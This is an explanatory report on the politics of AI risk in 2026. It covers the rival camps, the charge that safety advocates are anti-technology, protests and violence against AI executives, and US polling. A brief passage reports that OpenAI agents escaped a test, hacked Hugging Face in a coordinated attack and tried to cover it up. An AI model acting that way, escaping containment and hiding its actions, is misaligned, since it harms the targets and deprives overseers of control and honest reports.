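# Concern about AI risk, political coalitions and comparisons with earlier technology debates

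## The groups in the AI debate and what each fears

Concern about AI risk is worry that artificial intelligence will cause harm, from a chatbot giving a teenager bad advice to machines escaping human control and killing everyone. People who fear one of these often have little patience with the other. Specialists had argued about the subject for two decades before it moved to the center of American politics in September 2026. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), an NPR guide to the factions. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the leading companies to slow down, as The Indian Express reported in *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

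This report covers who is on each side of the AI debate and why, and what we can learn about how it will go from earlier fights over technology, such as those over nuclear power and genetically modified crops. It relies heavily on evidence from the United States because most of the polling and party conflict is American.

### What "AI risk" covers

The phrase "AI risk" covers harms that have little in common except the technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use means people using AI to do harm, such as by running scams, making fake intimate images, breaking into computers or perhaps getting help with a biological weapon. Malfunctions range from a system inventing a fact to "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's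 control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Systemic risks, such as lost jobs and weaker critical thinking in people who rely on the tools, arise from wide use, even when no one intends harm and nothing malfunctions.

The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on newer risks from the most capable systems. That is a reasonable choice for a scientific review, but some of the loudest critics of AI care most about several of the omitted harms. The three headings also have no separate category for harm to children or for the electricity bills of people who live near data centers, both of which matter a good deal in politics.

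The evidence is also uneven. Criminal use of AI is well documented, but concern about loss of control rested until recently on theory and laboratory studies, and the experts wrote in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such a risk. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. About 1,200 agents coordinated the attack and tried to cover it up, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. The incident made the February assessment look dated, but it still fell short of loss of control as the experts define it, because OpenAI could and did pause training and tighten its safeguards.

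The harms differ so much that a person can consistently worry about one and reject another. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who once worked with Google and later co-founded the company Adaption, does this. In an interview for NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, she named misinformation and AI agents with access to people's bank accounts as serious risks. But she said extinction "isn't a credible risk" and questioned why the discussion centers on one future event when there is evidence about the present. She also worries that a slowdown would let a few large companies set the pace for everyone else. A poll that asked only whether AI poses serious risks would group Hooker with people who expect it to cause human extinction.

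People in the AI debate sometimes use the same words for different fears. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt data center construction, Sanders talked at length about existential risk in the literal sense, while Ocasio-Cortez applied the word "existential" to issues such as deepfakes and electricity costs, as Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* pointed out. News coverage also varies. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared American outlets by political leaning and found that left- and right-leaning outlets gave misinformation about the same share of their AI risk coverage (21.6 and 20.8 percent), but differed on other risks. Within one risk category, right-leaning outlets concentrated on capabilities that could cause mass harm or extinction, while left-leaning outlets reported on far-right material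 in training data that leads chatbots to produce hate speech.

### The camps

**AI safety advocates** worry mainly about catastrophic harm from advanced AI, above all loss of human control. They argue that a system more intelligent than people would pursue goals that do not match human welfare, would gather power and resources to reach them, and could destroy humanity on purpose or as a side effect. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces this argument through the writings of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded that institute, is among the best-known advocates, as is Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on deep learning underlies today's systems. Some advocates go much further than any company does. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, for example, told The Indian Express for *The AI safety debate* that the world needs an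 immediate and indefinite international moratorium on the most advanced AI development. Opponents call AI safety advocates "doomers" and often treat them as enemies of technology in general.

**AI ethics critics** care most about the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, surveillance, the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. When safety advocates circulated an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause, the DAIR Institute (2023), a research group in this camp, replied that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the letter's sensible proposals. Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the faults of language models, still holds that view. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru argued that executives market faulty products as superintelligent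 and that this leads to "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules that should bind them.

**Accelerationists** want AI built faster and regard most restrictions as harmful. In their best-known text, the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that nearly every good thing depends on growth, and that growth depends on technology. Accelerationists fear stagnation, heavy regulation and, among the more nationalist, a Chinese victory in the AI race. They also accuse the big AI companies of using talk of danger to crush smaller rivals. Gebru makes a very similar complaint, but she wants companies held to account under the law, while Andreessen wants legal restrictions removed.

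**Populist critics** oppose AI companies in the name of workers, families or communities. Those on the left talk about oligarchs, jobs and utility bills. Motives on the right are more varied. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf found Republicans who wanted to protect children, jobs or the states' right to make their own laws, and others who objected on religious grounds. (MAGA, for "Make America Great Again", is President Trump's movement.) One of them called the attempt to build a mind greater than the human one "blasphemous". The two wings can share a platform but want different policies. Sanders has asked for a treaty with China, while Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, has asked for China to be cut off from American AI altogether.

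**The AI companies** are divided, though people often speak of them as one camp. Huamani, an Associated Press reporter, set out their positions in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call for a slower pace. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to a handful of companies controlling it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each company should handle its own safety, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips most of the others use, said no new laws were needed. Each of them has money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips if everyone builds faster, and a leading company may lose little from rules that a newcomer could not afford to meet. These interests are a reason to check their arguments carefully, but they do not show which arguments are wrong.

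NPR's guide divides the field somewhat differently. It has no heading for the populist left, so Sanders appears in the passage on the populist right as Bannon's unlikely partner, and it spreads the company executives across the other factions. It also separates "safetyists" from effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its money into preventing catastrophes. In the guide's account, effective altruists fund safety work, while safetyists do it and campaign for it. This distinction seems shaky, since the guide's first example of an effective altruist is Yudkowsky, who would be a safetyist by that test. For most political purposes, the two can be treated as one group.

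The guide adds one position missing from the five groups above. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will matter as much as electricity did but will change society over decades, because organizations adopt new tools slowly however fast the tools improve. They expect people to remain in control, and they think drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be normal in this sense. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still counts extinction among the "valid things to worry about" and is glad that people study it.

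### Why the camps do not fit on a left-right scale

In most arguments about business, the left wants government to do more and the right wants it to do less. In the AI debate, people also disagree about how dangerous the technology will be. A person's position on one question does not settle their position on the other, so it helps to treat them as two axes.

| Group | How dangerous is advanced AI? | How far should government restrain business? |
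|---|---|---|
| AI safety advocates | Possibly fatal to humanity | Far; some want a complete halt |
| AI ethics critics | Extinction is a distraction; present harms are serious | Far |
| Accelerationists | Much less dangerous than falling behind | Hardly at all |
| Populist critics | Opinions vary widely | Far |
| "Normal technology" | Serious, slow and manageable | Somewhat; no drastic measures |
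| Anthropic, OpenAI | Gravely dangerous if built too fast | Some binding safety rules |
| Meta, Nvidia | Manageable by each company | Little beyond present law |

These placements are rough, and some individuals don't fit them. Musk thinks AI may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but he doubts that officials without deep technical knowledge can judge whether a model is fit for release, and he would rather have competitors test each other's models. He is therefore high on the first axis and low on the second. The New York Times had the same difficulty when it mapped the main figures in September 2026. *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* sorted executives by whether they wanted to slow down or speed up and politicians by whether they wanted to regulate, and concluded that the divisions "do not follow familiar lines".

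The pattern predates the latest alarm. *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (Mehlman and Perault, 2024) described a new split between people who trust government to write good rules for AI and people who expect such rules to protect established companies from competition. Its best example is a British parliamentary report on language models, which supported a warning about regulatory capture by citing both Andreessen's investment firm and the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns to break up corporate power. Mehlman and Perault class both as skeptics of AI regulation. That is correct, but an antitrust campaigner wants government to restrain business firmly by other means, so the second axis has to cover restraint in general rather than one kind of AI law.

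Survey evidence also supports the two-axis picture. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. Respondents favored safety over innovation by 12 percentage points. Left-right ideology predicted neither their general support for regulation nor the kind of regulation they chose, but people who saw AI as risky leaned more strongly toward safety. The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, so the result may not apply to fears of extinction. Ideology also differs from party loyalty, and a finding across seven countries doesn't rule out a party divide in one of them.

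*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of optimists and pessimists who had appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast, traces their disagreement about AI's danger mostly to different forecasts and different ideas of cause and effect, and much less to different morals. If so, events could in principle change minds. This seems a fair account of the dispute between safety advocates and accelerationists, but it fits the one between safety advocates and ethics critics less well. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) says safety advocates treat the problem as one of control, while ethics critics treat it as one of justice. More evidence about loss of control would not by itself settle whose injuries should come first.

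Another weakness of the picture is that it puts a safety advocate in the same corner as a left-wing populist who believes in extinction risk. Both want government to act, but they may distrust each other and disagree a good deal about what it should do first. One of Sanders's advisers has accused safety groups of "coziness" with AI development, and Transformer judged safety concerns to be "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, behind labor and environmental groups with far more members.

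### Some political terms

A *partisan gap* is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Republicans and Democrats who give the same answer to a survey question. If 60 percent of Republicans and 70 percent of Democrats agreed with a statement about AI, the gap would be 10 points. The gap can differ from question to question, so the parties might agree about chatbots and children but split over federal regulation. *Salience* is how much an issue affects people's votes, which is separate from their opinion on it. For example, someone may tell a pollster that AI needs strict rules but vote based only on grocery prices.

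An *elite cue* is a signal from a trusted politician or commentator that tells followers what their side believes. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast and opposes AI, told Woolf that people look to politicians "for social proof". According to Allen, Trump signals to his supporters that the technology companies are the good guys, and Republicans who attack those companies send the same voters the opposite signal.

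A *super PAC* is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Andreessen and others founded one, Leading the Future, to back candidates who favor AI and campaign against those who want to regulate it.

*Pre-emption* is a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. It matters here because several states have passed AI laws while Congress has hesitated. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Left-wing Democrats, union leaders, religious conservatives and far-right populists fought the clause, and the Senate removed it by 99 to 1.

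## Why AI safety advocates are called anti-technology

The idea that people who warn about AI must dislike technology is older than ChatGPT. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that campaigns for faster innovation, gave its annual "Luddite Award" to the scientists and public figures who had warned during 2015 that AI might destroy humanity. The most prominent were Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. ITIF (2016) announced that the group had won 27 percent of a public vote on ten nominees. The other nominees included campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", an American group that fights genetically modified food, and states that had banned red-light cameras. When it published the nominations, ITIF (2015) had described such people as wanting a world "largely free of risk, innovation, or uncontrolled change".

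ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said in announcing the award that Musk and Hawking were not Luddites themselves, and that hardly anyone had invested as much as Musk in advancing AI research. He faulted them for giving "aid and comfort" to a Luddite mood in the public. The choice of Musk looks odder still because the previous award, for 2014, went mainly to state governments that had stopped his company, Tesla, from selling its cars directly to customers, according to ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*.

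Marc Andreessen revived the charge more heatedly in 2023. In June, his *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) described fear of AI as a moral panic like those over electric lighting, cars and radio. He allowed that a panic may contain a legitimate concern, but he also wrote that AI risk researchers "are paid to be doomers" and likened the movement to California's cults. His manifesto that October listed "existential risk", along with sustainability, tech ethics and "the limits of growth", among the slogans of a sixty-year campaign "against technology and against life" (quoted by 404 Media). According to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), he would have had a powerful argument about the risks of slowing innovation if he had left out the list.

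David Sacks brought the argument into government as President Trump's adviser on AI. In November 2025 he blamed American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors, as Roytburg reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). Two months later he warned that pessimism could cause the United States to lose the AI race, according to Fortune (2026).

### The original Luddites

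The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. ITIF describes Ned Ludd as their leader, but he was almost certainly a legend whose name the workers signed to threatening letters. Many Luddites earned their living on machines. The knitters of Nottinghamshire had used the stocking frame for generations, and they smashed the frames of employers who cut wages, hired untrained workers or made shoddy goods, while often leaving a neighbor's frame alone. The popular picture is partly true, since the cloth finishers of Yorkshire did attack a new machine because it replaced them. But most Luddites wanted a say in how employers used machinery and who gained from it.

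Several writers now use "Luddite" as a compliment for this reason. In Undark's *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer*, the scientists Cristopher Moore and C. Brandon Ogbunu describe today's "AI Luddites" as "not so much anti-tech as pro-human". They argue that the new Luddites, like the old ones, want ownership and control of the technology, and that refusing to use it would only leave vulnerable people worse off. The label fits an illustrator or screenwriter bargaining over AI rather well, but it fits AI safety advocates less well, whether it is meant as praise or criticism. Nottingham knitters objected to the owners of the frames, whereas people who fear loss of control think AI may end up outside any owner's control. Dividing the profits more fairly would not address their main worry.

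The anti-technology label fits the history badly, but AI safety advocates seem to attract it mainly because of four visible features: they ask for a technology to stop, argue from a disaster that has not happened, protest in the street, and do so alongside environmental groups.

### The demand to stop

Some safety advocates do want a technology stopped for good. Morgan (2026) reported for UnHerd that Stop AI, a San Francisco group, seeks a permanent international ban on artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI as capable as people at most cognitive tasks), and on anything more capable. The ban would remain whatever safety research found. The group's members may welcome other technologies, but they fully oppose this one.

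Other demands that sound similar are much weaker. In March 2026 the Stop the AI Race campaign marched on the offices of AI companies in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* paraphrased one of its demands as asking chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else does too. Someone eager for superhuman AI could support that demand if they thought the present race was a dangerous way to get it. The heads of several leading companies came close to endorsing it in September, when they backed a slower pace.

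Organizers of the "Freeze AI" walkout of October 20, 2026 wanted a halt to new AI development until the public had more say in its use, a share in its economic benefits and stronger safety protections, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*. This could be a short delay or a ban, depending on who decides when the public has enough say. Demands also varied by location. In Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*, a Denver organizer said the demand included a statewide moratorium and "real guardrails" for data centers. A state legislature could grant both without slowing AI research elsewhere.

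A useful test of any such demand is to ask what would satisfy it. Andreessen asked the people he was attacking a version of this question: what is the testable hypothesis, and how would anyone know that the danger zone was near? The challenge is fair. Calls for a pause "until it is safe" often lack a good answer, so critics may suspect that no answer would ever be enough. But arguments about new risks commonly lack a finished test, and this is weak evidence of hostility to technology. If wanting to limit one technology were enough to make someone anti-technology, the label would also cover everyone who supports a ban on red-light cameras. ITIF was consistent and applied it to them too.

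### The reasoning from precaution

Andreessen's deeper complaint was that because nobody can rule out a catastrophe, the alarmists conclude that everyone must take "a precautionary stance", whatever the consequences. He was referring to the *precautionary principle*. In the version that *Thoughts on the Precautionary Principle* (Menke, 2015) takes from Wikipedia, the principle applies when an action may harm the public or the environment and scientists have not agreed that it is harmless. The burden of proof then falls on the people who want to act, who must show that the action is safe.

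The principle grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s, where it was called *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly the principle of foresight, and air pollution was a central concern. Andreessen's manifesto instead describes it as originating as a way to stop civilian nuclear power, a claim discussed in a later section. Ministers from the United Nations' European region adopted an influential version at Bergen, Norway, in 1990. Under the Bergen wording, which is milder than the one Menke quotes, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off preventive measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. It doesn't specify who has to prove what, or how much prevention is worth paying for.

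People who want developers to prove an AI system safe before they build it are applying the strong version of the precautionary principle, and Andreessen describes them correctly. But many arguments for AI safety start from an estimate of the risk. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests whether its safety methods hold up, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. For anyone who believes the risk is that high, ordinary prudence would be enough to justify slowing down, just as it leads people to insure a house against a much smaller risk of fire.

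A critic can still reject the number, since it is a judgment and nobody has a way to measure the true figure. A critic who thinks it is one in a million should argue for that, but the dispute is then about how dangerous AI is. The standard objection to the precautionary principle is that it lets a remote possibility block a large and likely benefit. That objection has little force against someone who does not think the possibility is remote.

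The charge is also somewhat ironic, because a good part of the AI safety movement began among transhumanists, who were some of the fiercest opponents of the precautionary principle. Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. *Fatal to the Future* (2010), an essay linked to the website of the transhumanist philosopher Max More, calls the principle "ultra-conservative", in the sense that it protects whatever already exists. The essay also criticizes an "unholy alliance" between religious conservatives and extreme environmentalists against biotechnology. Some intellectual descendants of the transhumanists now side with a similar alliance against the AI companies.

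### Marches, hunger strikes and blockades

For most of the AI safety movement's history, its members took jobs in AI laboratories, advised governments and wrote long blog posts. They began protesting late, and their protests are still small. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes the San Francisco march on March 21, 2026 as the largest AI safety protest in American history. Transformer estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended.

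The smaller actions have drawn more attention. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, taking only vitamins and electrolytes and using a chalkboard to tell the company to stop racing toward general intelligence. A few days after he started, Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI safety researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. Members of Stop AI, which Reichstadter helped found and has since left, have blocked the entrances of office buildings and chained doors shut. PauseAI, where Reichstadter met his Stop AI co-founder, forbids its members to break the law.

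These methods come from other causes, and so do some of the people who use them. As Morgan recounts, Reichstadter went on hunger strike over climate change in 2022, and in the same year he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Felix de Simone, an organizer at PauseAI US, started out in environmental policy, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Someone who sees a hunger striker with a chalkboard will probably think of environmental protest, which is roughly where the tactic came from. But the tactic is a poor guide to what the protester thinks of technology, since people also use such tactics to gain a part in an institution, as the suffragettes did when they courted arrest to win the vote.

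Some safety advocates worry about this impression. The writer Anton Leicht has argued that a popular movement would risk linking reasonable organizations with "perceived crackpot protesters". Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that a radical fringe can help a cause by drawing attention to it or can taint everyone in it, particularly if people turn violent. As an example of a fringe helping, she cites Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks the public disliked. In its research, her group credits the roadblocks with making home insulation a much bigger issue, which more moderate campaigners then used to win policy changes. This is only one case, and it may not apply to AI.

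### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the risk of extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. Police also arrested two people, reportedly unconnected to Moreno-Gama, for shooting at Altman's house within the next 48 hours, and released them while the investigation continued.

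PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". It had made a similar statement late in 2025, as had Stop AI, after a threat that a Stop AI activist had purportedly made put OpenAI's offices into lockdown. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had earlier parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which Sherman told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. (Sherman said that he regretted the language and had meant that the public would want to shut them down.)

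Andreessen had written in 2023 that AI alarmists were already calling for violence. He was referring to an article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which proposed that governments enforce an international ban on the largest AI systems and be willing to bomb a data center that broke it. This is an extreme proposal, but it concerns what states should do under a treaty and does not justify anyone burning down a house. We also can't learn much from one man's alleged crime about the many people who have read the same articles and not committed one. At most, the case suggests that belief in extinction can be part of the thinking of someone who turns to violence, as many other beliefs have been, including correct ones.

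Abrams (2026), an extremism researcher, discusses the Altman attack alongside an earlier shooting in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*. Four days before the Altman attack, a gunman fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a local data center project. The gunman left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS", which did not mention superintelligence. Abrams argues that anti-technology violence has been tied to the far right and the far left in the past and is now becoming a worldview in its own right. elDiarioAR's *El avance sin control de la IA dispara el extremismo antitecnológico* nevertheless describes the backlash against AI as overwhelmingly nonviolent.

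The researchers give the AI industry a large share of the blame for anti-tech violence. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) argues that talk of apocalypse makes people readier to accept extreme acts, and most of its examples are statements by executives, including Altman and Musk. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage of the Royal Military College of Canada blames "AI evangelism", the constant message that AI will change everything and that no one can stop it (The National, *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, 2026). Transformer is more skeptical about the effect of apocalyptic warnings, noting that decades of dire talk about the climate have not produced the violence against oil executives that one might have expected. I would not call either case proven, since there have been too few attacks to separate the effect of rhetoric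 from other causes.

Veilleux-Lepage and Mauro Lubrano, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, both cautioned against treating organized opposition to data centers, or calls for regulation, as extremism. Abrams has a practical reason to agree, because American law enforcement agencies have begun to monitor local opposition to data centers as a possible national security threat. Careless use of the label may therefore have consequences for people who only attended a council meeting.

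### The allies

The strongest evidence for the label comes from AI safety advocates' allies. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the web page that advertised the October 20 walkout, lists 18 partner organizations. At least two, Stop the AI Race and Montreal researcher David Krueger's nonprofit Evitable, belong to the AI safety movement. Food & Water Watch, Public Citizen and the Sunrise Movement appear near them on the page.

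Two of these groups have long records of opposing other technologies. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, is against nuclear power and has campaigned for years against genetically modified food, including a fast-growing salmon that American regulators eventually approved. Public Citizen, which the consumer advocate Ralph Nader founded in 1971, has opposed nuclear power since the 1970s. Someone who believes those campaigns did great harm, as Andreessen plainly does about nuclear power, will see the walkout as the same organizations opposing yet another technology, and will be right about these two.

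The other groups on the list give much less support to the charge. The Sunrise Movement is a climate group best known for campaigning for a Green New Deal, which calls for a rapid, government-led expansion of wind and solar power. That is hard to describe as anti-technology. Women's March, Voters of Tomorrow, Make the Road States and National Nurses United formed around women's rights, young people's votes, immigrant communities and nursing. They have joined a coalition against powerful companies that happen to make AI.

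Accounts of the day support this. More than 50 places were due to take part. Students at Florida A&M University talked about surveillance and about software that rejects job applicants. At the Colorado School of Mines, where many students will become engineers, the organizer mentioned cheating, the climate and computer science graduates who cannot find work. In Boston, the president of the state teachers' union called for "Schools, not screens", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026), which does sound like a general objection to technology, at least in classrooms. Irreplaceable's page quotes AI researchers on human extinction near the top and covers jobs, climate and privacy further down. It gives as its model the 1982 nuclear freeze rally, which was a protest against nuclear weapons rather than reactors.

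Other joint actions that autumn were even less about stopping a technology. Trazzi, by then an organizer with Stop the AI Race, joined organizers from Sunrise, a tenants' coalition and a technology workers' group on a radio program about a September rally in San Francisco. The protesters wanted OpenAI to stop working for the military and for ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, and to sign a pledge to protect the midterm elections, according to KALW's *'CloseAI'* (2026). The month before, Sunrise and two other groups had occupied the lobby of OpenAI's Washington office, where police arrested 13 people. The speakers quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stop Stealing Our Future'* (2026) complained about jobs, drinking water and money in politics, and none mentioned a machine takeover.

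Safety advocates disagree about whether to ally with general opponents of AI. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety in 2021, told Transformer that such an alliance would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstand the problem. His example was data centers' water use, a major complaint in local campaigns. Understanding AI agrees with the safety advocates who think the issue is greatly exaggerated. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues instead that safety advocates will never match the industry's money unless they join people with more immediate complaints. An alliance whose members dispute each other's facts is weak evidence that they share a philosophy. But if McCoy's side wins, safety advocates may spend more time demanding things that opponents of other technologies also want, such as data center moratoriums.

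### Accused of loving technology too much

Many founders of AI safety wanted superhuman AI before they feared it. Yudkowsky's institute began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, which aimed to build such a system sooner. Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) later introduced a wide public to the fear of extinction from AI. The book also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. Daniel Filan, who works at the AI testing group METR, once compared the result to a world in which people terrified of climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

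When the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed effective altruists in 2019, about 72 percent placed themselves on the left or center-left and about 3 percent on the right or center-right. These figures are only a rough guide to the politics of AI safety advocates, because they are several years old and the two groups overlap heavily but are not the same. The figures might help explain why Republicans such as Sacks distrust the movement, but they are not evidence that its members dislike technology, since technology companies employ many people on the left and many people who object to vaccines are on the right.

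Replying to Sacks in 2025, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, told Roytburg that technology and scientific progress had "drastically improved human well-being" and that much of the organization's work therefore focused on them. An organization under attack has an obvious motive to say this, but it would be strange for an anti-technology foundation to say it to its supporters.

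Some of the movement's opponents accuse it of the opposite fault, excessive enthusiasm for technology. In a September 2026 interview, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, called effective altruism a "doomsday cult" that had long prophesied the end of humanity and said its followers were obsessed with creating "a machine god", according to Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026). Townhall presented both remarks as criticism of the "anti-AI movement", although wanting to build a god out of AI would be hard to reconcile with opposing AI.

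Critics on the left have developed the accusation into a theory. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping schools of thought: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians expect technology to free people from aging and scarcity, and singularitarians expect machine intelligence to transform the world. Cosmists envision a future in space, rationalists here are the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who will live in the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that these schools descend from twentieth-century eugenics and treat AGI as the way to reach utopia.

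Monthly Review's *Tech billionaires, the AI threat and resistance* says that these ideologies "all embrace transhumanism", and mocks the hope that trillions of sentient beings will live contentedly in space. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, describes the belief in imminent superintelligence as cult-like. She complains that mainstream commentators ignore its stranger tenets but accept as settled fact many conclusions that rest on it, such as the claim that AI is the most transformative technology of all time. Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It*, goes further and argues that warnings of a rogue AI hide the reactionary aims of the industrialists who issue them.

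The theory is right that accelerationists and safety advocates both believe superhuman AI is possible, perhaps soon, and would change everything. They often share friends and donors as well. But they draw opposite conclusions about what to do next, and it is hard to explain why Andreessen and Yudkowsky would each like to see the other's policies fail if they share one faith. The argument from ancestry is also weak. If some early transhumanists were eugenicists, that is a reason to examine their successors' values closely, but it has no bearing on whether a powerful AI system would stay under human control. Some on the left resist the theory too. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) disagrees with the many leftists who dismiss the alarm as "criti-hype", criticism that flatters the industry by exaggerating the power of its products. *Taking AI Safety Seriously* (Hauser, 2026) complains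 that safety advocates who truly feared catastrophe would be more willing to give up some of their other policy preferences to prevent it. This amounts to saying that they are too comfortable with the industry, which would make no sense if they were its sworn enemies.

This testimony is good evidence about the anti-technology label because it comes from people with no wish to help the movement. It applies best to the founders, funders and researchers. Newer recruits have often joined for other reasons. Sherman, the man who lost his job over the remark about burning laboratories, is a television producer from Baltimore who knew nothing about AI until he read Yudkowsky's article in *Time*. Someone who joins for that reason may never have heard of transhumanism and may have no strong feelings about technology either way. If the movement keeps growing, its founders' enthusiasm for technology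 will become a less reliable guide to its members' views.

### Where the label is accurate

The label "anti-technology" is accurate for people who oppose many kinds of technology. Food & Water Watch comes reasonably close, having campaigned against nuclear reactors, genetically modified crops and now AI development. The label is also accurate in a narrower sense for Stop AI, which wants to ban one technology permanently. It is wrong for a researcher who works at an AI company and wants a slower pace, or a campaigner who would accept advanced AI once someone could show how to control it. For anyone in between, it helps to ask which other technologies they have opposed and what would persuade them to accept AI.

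## What surveys show about who is worried

Very few people who worry about AI have ever joined a march. Polls include the others, but the results can look contradictory. In September 2026, one American survey found Democrats 24 points more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious. CBS News reported from another survey, by the same polling firm in the same week, that opinion did not closely follow party. Most of these conflicts shrink when one compares the questions asked. The partisan gap differs for general feelings about AI, belief that it threatens humanity, support for regulation, trust in the government to regulate it, and favorable opinions of OpenAI.

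### General worry

The nonpartisan Pew Research Center has the longest series of comparable surveys. Since 2021 it has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the percentage in each party who chose "more concerned", counting independents with the party they lean toward.

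| Year | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 | 31 | 37 |
| 2022 | 45 | 31 | 38 |
| 2023 | 59 | 46 | 52 |
| 2024 | 55 | 46 | 51 |
| 2025 | 50 | 51 | 50 |
| 2026 | 49 | 56 | 52 |

Republicans were at first 14 points more likely than Democrats to be concerned about AI, and the gap was still 13 points in 2023. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) found the parties level in June 2025, based on interviews with 5,023 adults. A year later Democrats were 7 points more likely to be concerned, so the tie now looks like a passing stage in a shift between the parties. The share of all adults who are concerned, about half, has barely moved since 2023, but the partisan makeup of that group has changed.

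Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI rose from 45 to 63 percent among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. It hardly changed among moderates in either party.

The phrase "daily life" in the question probably makes people think of chatbots and customer service lines, not of machines escaping control. The question also measures the balance between excitement and concern rather than the strength of either, so someone who is both thrilled and terrified by AI gives the same answer, "equally", as someone who is mildly interested and mildly uneasy.

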